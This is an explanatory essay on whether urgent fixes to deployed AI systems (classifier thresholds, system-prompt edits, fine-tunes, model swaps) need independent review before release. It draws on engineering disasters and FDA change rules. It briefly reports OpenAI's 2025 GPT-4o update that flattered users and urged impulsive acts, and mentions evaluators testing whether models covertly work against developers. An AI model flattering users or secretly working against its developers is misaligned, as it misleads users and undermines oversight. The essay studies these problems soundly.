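# Should an urgent fix to a deployed AI system be independently reviewed before release?

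## What changes when a deployed AI system is fixed in a hurry

An urgent fix is a change that a developer makes to an AI system already in use, faster than the normal release process allows, to stop or reduce a harm. The system might be a chatbot, a coding assistant or an agent that acts on the internet by itself. The fix might address bad advice to someone in distress, or a jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests to get past the system's safeguards. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change the system for every user within hours.

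Engineers and product regulators have long had to decide when a repair amounts to a new design that someone other than the repairer must check. The same question now applies to AI. In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, withdrew Claude Fable 5 for security reasons and got permission to bring it back 18 days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

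A design change is one that can invalidate the evidence people used to judge the system safe. Retraining the model is almost always a design change, but correcting a spelling mistake on the login page is not. Most urgent fixes fall somewhere between these two, and classifying them requires knowing which part of the system they change.

### The parts of a deployed system

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, define a model as trained parameters plus an architecture, and a system as the model plus further components, among them an interface for inputs and outputs. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and every answer comes out of them. Around the weights sit several things that a developer can change without touching them:

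- The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before each conversation.
- A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that labels requests or answers as allowed or not allowed.
- Routing is the set of rules that determine which model answers a given request.
- Tool access is what the model can do besides write text, such as browse the web or run code.

A guardrail is any part meant to prevent harmful behaviour, so a classifier or a single sentence in the system prompt can be one. The boundary between model and system can matter in court. Sun and colleagues cite a case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because the components they had added drew out the behaviour.

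Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, point out that governance rules mostly apply to the weights, while many changes after release happen in the layers around them. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Most published substantial safety tests, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the system now answering requests is the one the company tested. The model name doesn't reliably identify the version in use. Over nineteen months, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases. Test results can therefore go out of date without anyone outside the company knowing, and an urgent fix is one way this happens.

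### Four fixes

Fix (a) is a stricter classifier threshold. A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the system blocks any request that scores at or above a cut-off. Making the threshold stricter means lowering that cut-off. This requires no training and leaves the weights unchanged, so an engineer can do it in minutes. The main side effect, blocking more harmless requests, is predictable in kind.

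When a fix makes a filter stricter, it is hard to foresee how many more harmless requests the filter will block, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of 10 million daily requests are harmful. Lowering the filter's cut-off reduces the share of harmful requests it misses from 10% to 5%, and raises the share of harmless requests it blocks from 1% to 3%. The change stops 50 more harmful requests a day and blocks about 200,000 more harmless ones.

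Developers accept this trade knowingly. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company sets its classifiers to block requests it knows are probably benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Blocked requests to Fable 5 go to a weaker Claude model, so with a stricter threshold the weaker model answers more requests. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (Understanding AI) reports that the question "What is protein?" went to the weaker model shortly after the launch and got a normal answer a day or so later.

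Moving a threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. To reduce both, the developer has to build a better classifier, which is slow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules on what to block, consulting experts, producing new training data, retraining the classifier and checking that it still caught dangerous biology. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

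Fix (b), a new line in the system prompt, can be nearly as quick as moving a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to its model GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that turned out to be sycophantic: it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The problem was clear by Sunday the 27th, and late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt, which it credits with reducing much of the harm. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the edit and found that the old one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference.

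A line added to a prompt can have unintended effects because it applies to every conversation and interacts with the other lines. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding assistant, Claude Code, to curb long-winded replies. The Decoder reported that it limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Anthropic found that the instruction, in combination with other prompt changes, hurt the quality of the code, and removed it four days later. Broader tests showed a 3% drop. The change was routine and had gone through weeks of internal testing without any sign of trouble, according to InfoQ (2026), whereas an urgent fix written on a Sunday night gets far less testing.

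Fix (c) is a safety fine-tune, in which the developer trains the weights further to change how the model handles harmful or sensitive requests. Someone has to collect examples, run the training and test the result. Finishing within days would be quick. Anthropic needed several weeks for a classifier, a smaller model with one job, which suggests that a fine-tune often takes longer than days.

The side effects of changing a model's weights are also much harder to predict, because the same weights produce its answers about medicine, tax and poetry. Training uses reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely and others less. According to OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode, the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that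 together they weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The update was not meant as a safety fix, but safety fine-tuning changes the weights in the same way. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites earlier fine-tuning studies as a reason to repeat safety checks from version to version, and recommends testing the complete configuration that users will get, including memory and tool rules.

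Fix (d) replaces the underlying model. This can be quick if a substitute is already running, because it may only require rerouting requests. Otherwise it takes months. Either way, everything can change at once, including parts that nobody edited. *AI Assurance* (2026) treats a prompt as a specification of behaviour that a different model may interpret differently, for example by following some instructions more strictly or refusing more readily. In a business application, a user's question may pass through separate steps for safety checking, sorting by intent, rewriting, answering and formatting. Each step has its own prompt, which needs checking again with the new model.

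Fast fixes are not always small. Adding a line to a prompt takes an evening and affects every user, and a quick model swap can change everything the system does. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its own case, that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Abraham and Bucknall propose judging a change largely by its effects. They would require a full new evaluation when a change shifts the system's abilities beyond a set threshold, significantly alters what it refuses, or introduces a new dangerous ability. An edit to a prompt or classifier without such effects would need only a logged disclosure. Under this proposal, adding a single sentence can count as a design change, but developers have to run tests to find out whether it does, and they have the least time for those tests in an emergency.

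### Rollback and interim restriction

Two other responses add nothing new to the system. One is rollback, which means returning to an earlier version that the developer had already approved and used. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o on the Monday, after the prompt edit. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Rollback does not help if the older version has the same fault, as it may well have with a newly discovered jailbreak. It can also leave the old weights running under a system prompt written for newer ones, a combination that nobody has tested.

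Interim restriction means switching off a model, a feature or a group of users' access until a fix is ready. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out a range of such measures. A developer can block certain users, cap the number of requests per hour, remove features, forbid high-stakes uses, cut off tools, or shut the model down altogether. It can also keep service running for a list of approved customers, such as emergency services, while everyone else waits. At the far end of their range is a ban on bringing the model back until an independent review approves it. (They also include new output filters and retraining to remove a dangerous ability. Those add something to the system, so they belong with the fixes.)

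Restricting a deployed AI system harms the people who depend on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues note that few users depended on either by then. Shutting down a model that other companies have built into their products can break those products, and they warn that in some industries this could lead to deaths.

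### Who checks, and what a check decides

Independent reviewers are people who examine a change they did not make and do not answer to those who made it. They may work inside or outside the company.

The lowest level of checking is the team's own tests, which are not independent. OpenAI says it uses automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations and trials with a small number of users. Before the April 2025 update, the automated results were good and the trial users liked the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the other results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

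The next level up is review by a separate internal team. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks, provides for a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company, which recommends safeguards. Company leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Such a group can look at a change from outside the team that made it, but it cannot stop the change by itself.

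In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside evaluators that will work with access to its internal systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, which include testing whether models could covertly work against their developers and looking for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations. None of these tasks involves checking individual fixes before release. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen.

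Finally, a regulator can have the legal power to forbid a release, and its review can become re-certification, which is a new formal approval of a changed product by a regulator or an accredited body. A reviewer can check what one change might break and, if the change is small, report in an afternoon. Re-certification covers whether the whole product, as changed, still meets the required standard, and the product may not be lawful to sell until it is approved. People who oppose "review" of urgent fixes are sometimes thinking of re-certification.

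*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other AI systems that act physically, recommends an impact analysis for every safety-relevant change. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while changes to core behaviour or physical abilities may require evaluating the system again. The paper does not recommend complete recertification each time a problem is found.

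### The dilemma

Waiting for a review prolongs a harm that the developer knows about. Releasing without one may create a harm that nobody knows about yet. In rough terms, let *h* be the harm done per hour while the fault remains, and *T* the hours that a review takes. Let *p* be the chance that the fix contains a serious new fault, *d* the chance that the reviewers would find it, and *H* the harm it would do before someone noticed it in use. Waiting is then worthwhile when

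*h* × *T* < *p* × *d* × *H*.

The developer can often estimate *h* from complaints and logs, but has to guess at *p* and *H*, and people under pressure to act will tend to guess low. If a rollback or an interim restriction is possible, waiting means the inconvenience of an older or narrower service instead of continued harm from the fault. A staged release, in which the developer gives the change to a small share of users first and widens it if no fault appears, makes *H* smaller, but only if someone is measuring the right thing. OpenAI's small trial in April 2025 had no measure that would have identified the flattery as a problem. The choice is hardest when the old version has the same fault and many people cannot do without the service.

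There are three main positions on when to review an urgent fix. The first is to have someone independent examine every safety fix before release, because people in a hurry are poor judges of their own work. The second is for the developer to release the fix at once and submit it to review afterwards, because the present harm is certain and the new one is only possible. The third is to approve kinds of change in advance, with limits and tests attached, so that a fix within the limits can go out immediately and any other has to wait.

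## The case for independent review before any safety fix is released

People who want every safety fix reviewed first argue that evidence of a system's safety may not apply once the system is changed. Tests, calculations and experience in use show that a particular design is safe, and a fix produces a different design, however good the reason for the change. A team racing to stop a harm also has less time to look for side effects and more reason to hope there are none. They therefore want an independent reviewer to examine the fix before anyone relies on it.

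Supporters of this view argue that every safety fix needs independent review, not just the risky ones, because the people making a fix are often wrong about whether it is risky. Most of the evidence for this comes from engineering disasters, where investigators later worked out what a change had done and who had looked at it.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988). The case shows that a dangerous design change can look minor. The fatal change was made during the hotel's construction and no emergency prompted it, so the case isn't evidence about haste.

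The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof down through both walkways, and each rod had a separate nut supporting each walkway's beam. If each walkway put a load of *P* on each rod, the top of the rod carried 2*P*, but each nut carried only *P*.

The steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. The upper rod ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the lower rod ran from that beam to the second-floor walkway. The roof carried the same weight as before, but the lower walkway now hung from the upper one. Each nut under the fourth-floor beam therefore had to carry its share of both walkways' weight (2*P*) instead of the upper walkway's alone (*P*). Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one moves to hang from the other's ankles, the rope carries the same weight, but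 the upper person's hands carry twice as much.

The figures below come from the official report, the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), which reported 113 deaths. The figures are in pounds, for one connection between a rod and a fourth-floor beam.

| | One continuous rod | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Load to design for | 20,300 | 40,700 |
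| Strength expected under the building code | 33,900 | 68,000 |
| Estimated actual strength | 20,500 | 18,600 |
| Actual strength as a share of expected | about 60% | about 27% |

The original design was therefore also too weak, but the National Bureau of Standards concluded that it would have held the people on the walkways that evening. As built, the walkways could carry little more than their own weight. When they fell, the most heavily loaded connection was bearing about 21,400 pounds, roughly half the load it should have been designed to carry.

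Nobody recalculated the load when the design changed to a two-rod arrangement. *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, in STRUCTURE magazine, reports that the project engineer approved the change and vouched for it without doing the work he later admitted was necessary. A court upheld the loss of his licence, his supervisor's and their firm's. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all stamped the drawings showing the change as reviewed. A rule requiring only another signature would have changed nothing, because the reviewers needed to redo the calculation, which began with a single addition.

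### The Florida International University bridge

The 2018 Miami footbridge collapse is a closer parallel to an urgent fix, because the change involved was meant to repair a visible fault. The fullest account is *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

On 10 March 2018, builders placed a 174-foot concrete span over an eight-lane road for Florida International University. They then loosened the steel rods that squeezed the concrete in two of its diagonal members. Cracks that had first appeared at one joint in February got much worse. On 13 March the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, told the builder that the cracks were not a safety issue and recommended retightening the rods in the diagonal member at that joint. The builder ordered the work the next day as a "rushed request". On 15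 March a crew retightened the rods while traffic passed underneath, and the span fell, killing one worker and five people in vehicles.

Some of those involved had wanted a check before the work went ahead. The subcontractor that supplied the crew wrote that FIGG needed to analyse the bridge before any more work, and the builder replied that FIGG had already done so. The firm inspecting the construction learned of the retightening only that morning. It later recalled that someone at the same meeting had asked for the remedial work to be peer reviewed before it was carried out.

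FIGG's lead engineer saw no need for an independent review. He told investigators that retightening the rods was not a design change because it returned the span to its "pre-existing condition". The NTSB disagreed because the rest of the bridge had changed. The span now rested on different supports, the cracks suggested that the steel inside the joint had stretched badly or snapped, and the upper part of the joint had shifted. Restoring the old force could not undo any of these changes. Retightening the rods was in effect a rollback, and rolling back an AI model can go wrong in the same way if its system prompt has changed since the earlier version was in use.

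The NTSB found that the retightening changed the design. Before the work began, an independent engineer should have reviewed the plan, and a licensed professional engineer should have signed and sealed it. Florida required the reviewing firm to have no other role in the project and to verify the design with different software and its own methods, so that it would not repeat the designer's errors.

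FIGG did take precautions of its own, telling the crew to tighten the rods in steps of 50,000 pounds and to stop if the cracks grew. An inspector watched the cracks from the deck and saw no growth. Working in small steps, as in a staged release, gave no warning here.

The same report complicates the case for review, because an outside firm, Louis Berger, had independently reviewed the bridge and missed the design error that caused the collapse. The firm had cut its price from $110,000 to $61,000 and its schedule from ten weeks to seven. It did not analyse the joints or the separate stages of construction, and it lacked the state's qualification for this kind of bridge. The NTSB blamed the quality of that review and asked for stricter ones, concluding that a qualified check of the forces at every joint might have prevented the collapse.

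The bridge was already failing, which also complicates the example. Its cracks were more than 40 times wider than engineers usually accept in reinforced concrete. The retightening triggered the collapse, but the underlying cause was FIGG's miscalculation of the joint. A reviewer who only vetoed the work might have left a cracked span over traffic. A competent reviewer would probably have seen that the priority was now to get people out from under the bridge, rather than to choose a repair.

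### Flixborough and management of change

On 1 June 1974 an explosion at a chemical works near the English village of Flixborough killed 28 people. It followed two improvised fixes. The first created a fault, and the second was meant to work around it.

The plant made an ingredient of nylon by passing hot cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol, through six large reactors in a row. When one reactor developed a small leak, staff sprayed it with cooling water. Mundy explains in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that the water contained a nitrate additive that made the steel crack. Staff found the crack on 27 March and shut the plant down. The next day managers decided to remove the reactor and connect the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe, before anyone knew what had caused the crack or had properly assessed the idea.

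The openings on either side were 28 inches wide, at slightly different heights, and fitted with flexible metal bellows. Staff bridged them with a bent 20-inch pipe, whose layout someone sketched in chalk on the workshop floor, according to Chemistry World. They made one calculation, which showed that the pipe could withstand normal working pressure. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Flixborough Case History* notes that they did not consider how pressure inside a bent pipe would push it sideways and bend it, and did not consult the bellows maker's manuals.

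The temporary pipe then worked for nearly two months. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, a companion to Mundy's article, reports later calculations showing that the pipe could survive normal running but that its bellows would probably fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar. The plant's safety valves were set to open only at 11 bar, so the pressure could rise high enough to break the pipe without opening them. The staff could not learn this from weeks of trouble-free use, because the plant had not yet reached that pressure.

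*The Flixborough Disaster*, the Court of Inquiry's official report, found that the works engineer had left early in the year and nobody had replaced him. No mechanical engineer remained on site with the qualifications and authority to deal with a novel problem. In the court's view, overwork led one of the remaining engineers into error. Staff could call a senior engineer at a related company if they had problems. But according to Hansard (1975), the record of the British Parliament, the court concluded that nobody at their own company realized that bridging the gap raised any engineering design problems.

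That finding is the best argument for making review compulsory. When review is optional, people ask for it when they think they have a problem, so the fixes whose dangers they have missed go unreviewed. The staff at Flixborough thought they were doing a plumbing job, and FIGG's engineer in Miami thought he was putting things back as they were.

The court recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standard as the original plant. Chemical engineers turned this recommendation into management of change, a set procedure that a plant follows before altering anything. Mundy writes that the idea was not widely appreciated in 1974. It later became law in several countries, including the United States, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required it in a 1992 process-safety rule.

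Paragraph (l) of that rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals. It requires employers to have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect the process. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that meets the original design specification. An employer can therefore swap a worn valve for an identical one without following the procedures, but must follow them to replace a reactor with a bent pipe.

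Before making any other change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effects on safety, health and operating procedures, how long it will last, and who must authorise it. The employer must tell affected workers about the change and train them in it before the process restarts. The employer must also update the plant's safety information and written procedures if the change makes them out of date.

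Temporary changes are not exempt. OSHA's guidance, a nonbinding appendix to the rule, warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent if nobody controls them. It advises employers to set and monitor a time limit, and to make sure the equipment goes back to its original condition afterwards. Mundy recommends tracking these deadlines and counting how many temporary changes have stayed in place past them. An AI developer could do the same for a line added to a system prompt as an urgent fix. Otherwise, the line may stay there for months because nobody remembers why it was added.

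Paragraph (l) has no exemption or faster route for emergencies either. Companies have devised their own faster routes. According to Mundy, some let staff make an emergency change after a streamlined assessment and carry out a fuller one at the first opportunity. This is safe only if the streamlined version keeps the core steps and someone competent to judge the change is on duty at all hours.

The practice that grew out of Flixborough is milder than the strict position. It requires thought before every change, but the US rule doesn't require the reviewers to be independent, so a plant can authorise its own changes. Mundy lists as good practice an assessment team that includes the right specialists and is independent enough of whoever proposed the change. He doubts that a review would necessarily have caught the nitrate problem, because spotting it required both a chemist who knew the water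 and an engineer who knew how the steel could corrode.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine controlled by software, is the standard reply to the argument that software differs from steel and concrete because programmers can correct it so easily. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had left out some of the hardware safeguards of earlier models and relied on software instead.

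The second overdose happened in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they suspected one of the small switches that signaled the position of a turntable to the computer. The turntable moved different equipment into the path of the beam. The engineers changed how the machine read the switches, and the company announced that the new arrangement was at least 100,000 times safer, although it had admitted that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

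Four more patients then received massive overdoses. Two of them, treated in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986, died of their injuries. A timing fault unrelated to the switch caused the Tyler accidents. If an operator corrected the treatment settings quickly enough, the software could miss the correction and fire the wrong beam. As an immediate remedy, AECL told hospitals to take the cap off the key used for such corrections and tape over the contacts. The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, had another cause. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, and at zero the program skipped a safety check.

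The 100,000-fold improvement in safety that AECL calculated could only have applied to the fault it suspected. An independent reviewer could have seen this without finding the timing fault, by asking how AECL could calculate the improvement without knowing what caused the accident.

Outsiders proposed better fixes in the autumn of 1985. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to measure the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for extra hardware safeguards as well as software changes. Hardware that blocks a dangerous beam works whichever software fault is to blame. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same timing fault, but its hardware safeguards had kept it from hurting anyone. Proposals like these are probably the most useful thing an outsider can contribute to an urgent fix. The team that has just found a bug tends to blame the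 accident on that bug alone, while a newcomer is more likely to ask why a single bug could do so much damage.

### Who makes the argument for AI

The closest AI parallel to this position comes from driverless cars. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was the main author of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. The standard is built around a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a product is acceptably safe in a given use. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car stops for pedestrians at night and support this with test results, an analysis of the sensors and a record of past failures.

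Under UL 4600, a manufacturer that changes its product has to revisit its safety case. It identifies which claims depended on the changed part, checks whether the evidence for each still holds, and replaces any evidence that doesn't. The standard also calls for an independent assessor, from inside or outside the company, to examine the safety case. The amount of work depends on the change, ranging from little for a new dashboard colour to a great deal for a retrained vision system.

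The same method could be applied to a chatbot. Suppose a developer claims its model won't help users obtain dangerous drugs, and supports the claim with 5,000 test conversations. It then adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to be less preachy. All the tests used the old prompt, so strictly speaking they are evidence only about the earlier system. A reviewer would choose the tests whose results are most likely to change and ask the developer to rerun them. That might take an hour, and it would be a much better use of the time than reading the new line and judging it harmless.

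UL 4600 was written for products such as driverless cars, though, so applying it to chatbots is an extrapolation. It also doesn't require an outsider to approve each update. The strict version of the rule seems to have few defenders in AI, and neither Abraham and Bucknall nor O'Brien and colleagues propose it as a general rule. The engineering cases directly support a narrower rule than review of every guardrail edit: the team making a fix should not be the only one to decide whether it counts as a design change.

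Defenders of compulsory review can also cite an example from AI, OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025. Some expert testers had doubts about the update but could only advise. An independent reviewer with the power to hold back the release might have acted on the same hunch, although a reviewer who stopped every release that felt slightly off would also stop many good ones.

### The people harmed while reviewers work

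The strongest objection is that people are being hurt while the review takes place. If a chatbot is encouraging suicidal users to harm themselves, a twelve-hour review lets that continue for another twelve hours. Mundy sees a similar problem in chemical plants, where a slow process delays safety improvements and tempts people to bypass it.

Defenders reply that the developer can switch off the dangerous feature, or the whole model, and then review the fix without hurrying. In the formula from the previous section, the harm per hour, *h*, then becomes the much smaller harm done by the restriction.

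Suppose, for illustration, that a fault harms 10 users an hour and a review takes 12 hours, so waiting harms 120 people. The fix has a 5% chance of containing a serious new fault that would harm 5,000 people, and reviewers would catch such a fault half the time. Review then prevents harm to 0.05 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 125 people on average, which barely justifies the wait. If restricting the system during the review cuts the harm to 2 users an hour, waiting harms only 24 people and the review is clearly justified.

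Two engineering accidents suggest that a dangerous system can be taken out of service while its fix is reviewed. In Miami, the authorities had already agreed to close the whole road so that builders could move a bridge span into place. Nobody closed the road when cracks in the span grew, and the NTSB found that this made the outcome worse. It recommended that whoever is responsible for a bridge under construction close the bridge and the road underneath when they first find structural cracks, and keep both closed until supports can carry the bridge's full weight. At Flixborough, the plant was already shut down when managers chose the temporary pipe, so a longer review would have meant more lost production.

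The Therac-25 shows what can happen when a fix is reviewed without restricting the system's use in the meantime. After the Tyler accidents, the US Food and Drug Administration declared the machine defective and spent months negotiating a correction plan with AECL. Hospitals kept using their machines, and the last overdose happened during the negotiations. Regulators then got routine treatment stopped in February 1987, until AECL had completed a wider set of changes, including independent hardware safeguards. Regulators can impose long restrictions when they choose to, as when the US grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months.

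The weakness in this reply is that a restriction is itself a hurried change, so a strict rule would seem to require reviewing it too. Defenders of the rule therefore have to exempt restrictions, and the exemption is safest when the restriction keeps people away from the faulty system without changing it. Closing a road, for example, doesn't alter the bridge above it, and switching off a model altogether comes close to that. Cutting off one of the model's tools or moving its users to an older model is less clear-cut, because people then rely on a combination that may never have been tested. Going back a step can seem safer than it is, as it did to FIGG's engineer.

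A restriction can also do serious harm, both to cancer patients who need radiotherapy and to people who depend on an AI model. Keeping people out of danger in Miami and at Flixborough would have caused traffic jams and lost production, so neither disaster tests the rule where waiting and restricting are both dangerous. New York's Citicorp Center is a better test, because in 1978 engineers there faced a hidden structural weakness in an occupied skyscraper with a storm season approaching.

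## The case for releasing the fix first and reviewing it afterwards

In August 1978, welders began strengthening the frame of the Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan, because its engineer had worked out that a storm could bring it down. They didn't wait for anyone to finish reviewing the repair. People who want urgent fixes to AI systems released before review likewise argue that someone who knows of a continuing harm and can reduce it should do so now, report it at once, and accept that reviewers may later change or undo the fix.

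Supporters of releasing the fix first argue that choosing to wait also hurts people, and that the developer can usually reverse a fix that goes wrong. They still want a review, but they think that during it, the risk should fall on the people a new fault might hurt rather than on those the old fault is already hurting.

### The Citicorp Center

The tower stands on nine-storey columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners, and diagonal steel braces carry the wind loads down to them. In June 1978, after a question from an engineering student, the structural engineer William LeMessurier rechecked his design against winds that strike a corner and push on two faces at once. He found that these winds raised the load in some braces by 40%. He had also learned that his office had agreed to bolt the joints in the braces instead of welding them, which made the joints much weaker. He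 estimated that if a power cut stopped the machine that damped the tower's sway, the kind of storm that reaches New York about once every 16 years would be strong enough to break the weakest joint.

LeMessurier told Citicorp and the city's building officials, and the bank agreed to a repair within days. Crews welded steel plates over more than 200 joints, working at night when the offices were empty. Leslie Robertson, a structural engineer who had worked on the World Trade Center, advised from outside the design team, so someone independent was examining the work as it went on. Forecasters watched for storms, and officials planned how to evacuate the area. Hurricane Ella threatened the city early in September, when the welding was only partly done, but then turned out to sea. The crews finished in October.

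The repair suited this approach because a plate welded over a bolted joint adds strength and takes little away. Each night's work therefore left the tower safer, even if a reviewer later found fault with the overall plan. The retightening in Miami, by contrast, put more force into a joint that was already failing. An extra check that blocks some of an AI system's answers is more like the plates than retraining is, because retraining changes the answers themselves.

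Officials knew about the danger, but the people in and around the building did not. Citicorp described the welding as a precaution and said the building was safe. The city's newspapers were on strike for most of the repair, and the public learned the full story only in 1995, when Joe Morgenstern told it in *The New Yorker*. Tenants therefore had no chance to decide whether to stay.

Because the repair was kept secret, other engineers also couldn't check LeMessurier's figures for 17 years. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later recalculated the wind loads and questioned whether corner winds were as dangerous as he had believed. The repair may therefore have been less necessary than it seemed, but given what he knew in 1978, delaying it to find out would have been an unwise risk.

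### Changes that drug and device makers can make first

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to approve a significant change to an approved drug or high-risk medical device before the maker sells the changed version. An exception called "changes being effected" lets the maker sell the changed version before the FDA decides whether to approve it. The exception covers only certain changes, nearly all of them meant to make the product or its use safer.

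For drugs, the exception is a federal rule, 21 CFR 314.70(c)(6) (eCFR, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*). A company can start using a new label as soon as the FDA receives its application for the change, known as a supplement. The new label can add or strengthen a warning, make the dosing instructions safer, or delete a false claim, but it can't weaken a warning. Under this rule, the company can also tighten its quality controls, for example by adding a test that every batch must pass.

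A company generally needs FDA approval before changing a drug's formula, however urgent the reason, although it can ask for a faster review on public health grounds. For changes of moderate risk, the company can sell the changed product 30 days after the FDA receives a supplement describing the change, unless the agency replies that the change needs approval or that information is missing.

The FDA (2008) amended its rules to make clear that a label change of this kind must reflect newly acquired information, and that a new or stronger warning needs sufficient evidence that the product causes the harm. Without those requirements, companies could add many speculative warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, and doctors might stop reading them.

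The equivalent for high-risk devices is 21 CFR 814.39(d). According to FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*, it covers stronger warnings, safer instructions, the removal of misleading claims, and extra quality controls. The maker must explain the change in full, give the date it takes effect, and wait for the FDA to acknowledge that the change qualifies, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. The FDA therefore checks first what kind of change it is, and decides later whether it is a good one. Nobody at Flixborough made the first check, and an outsider could probably make it quickly for most fixes to a chatbot.

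The FDA has to approve a significant change to a device's software or design before release, even if the change would make the device safer. Draft guidance from the FDA applied the same rules to changes that a maker introduces in response to a recall. Because the route depends on the kind of change, an urgent redesign still needs approval first.

If the FDA later refuses a drug supplement, it can order the company to stop distributing drugs made with the new manufacturing process, and it can also reject a new label. Neither step undoes any harm to patients in the meantime, which is a good reason to limit the exception to changes that are unlikely to hurt anyone.

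Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could immediately issue a notice warning users that a chatbot gives unreliable advice on drug doses. It could perhaps also make a classifier's threshold stricter right away, which resembles adding a batch test because it rejects more answers without altering the model. A safety fine-tune is more like a new formula and would have to wait for review. The comparison breaks down if the classifier blocks answers that people urgently need.

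### Wyeth v. Levine

A company that is free to act before review can be blamed for failing to act. In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected the nausea drug Phenergan directly into her vein, a method called IV push. Some of the drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm.

The label warned of gangrene if the drug entered an artery but had no specific warning about IV push. Giving the drug through a drip would have removed almost all the risk. A Vermont jury found the manufacturer, Wyeth, negligent and awarded $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced because Levine had already settled with the clinic.

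Wyeth appealed, arguing that the FDA had approved the label and that federal law prevented the company from changing it on its own. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because Wyeth could have used the "changes being effected" rule to strengthen the warning. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, and Wyeth had known of the first since 1967. A new analysis of those old reports would have counted as newly acquired information under that rule. The FDA could have rejected the stronger warning afterwards, but Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have.

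State law imposed the duty to warn, and Wyeth had no excuse for failing to meet it because it could act before review. The same reasoning is a serious argument against requiring prior review of every AI fix. A developer that can change its system for every user within hours will struggle to explain why it left a known fault in place. If the law made it wait for a reviewer, it would have the excuse that Wyeth lacked. However, the ruling is about drug labels and doesn't settle what AI developers owe their users.

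The fix was also unusually low-risk. Justice Alito, dissenting, counted six warnings about IV push on the existing label, according to FDA Law Blog, and found it hard to see how another would have helped. He and the majority disagreed about how much good a stronger warning would have done, but neither had much reason to fear that it would injure a patient in some new way, whereas a new line in a system prompt can cause new harm.

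### Security patches and emergency IT changes

Under guidance the FDA issued in 2016, medical device makers generally don't need advance approval for a software change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity. They do have to check that the change doesn't affect what the device does for patients. If it does, or if they add other improvements to the same update, they may need approval.

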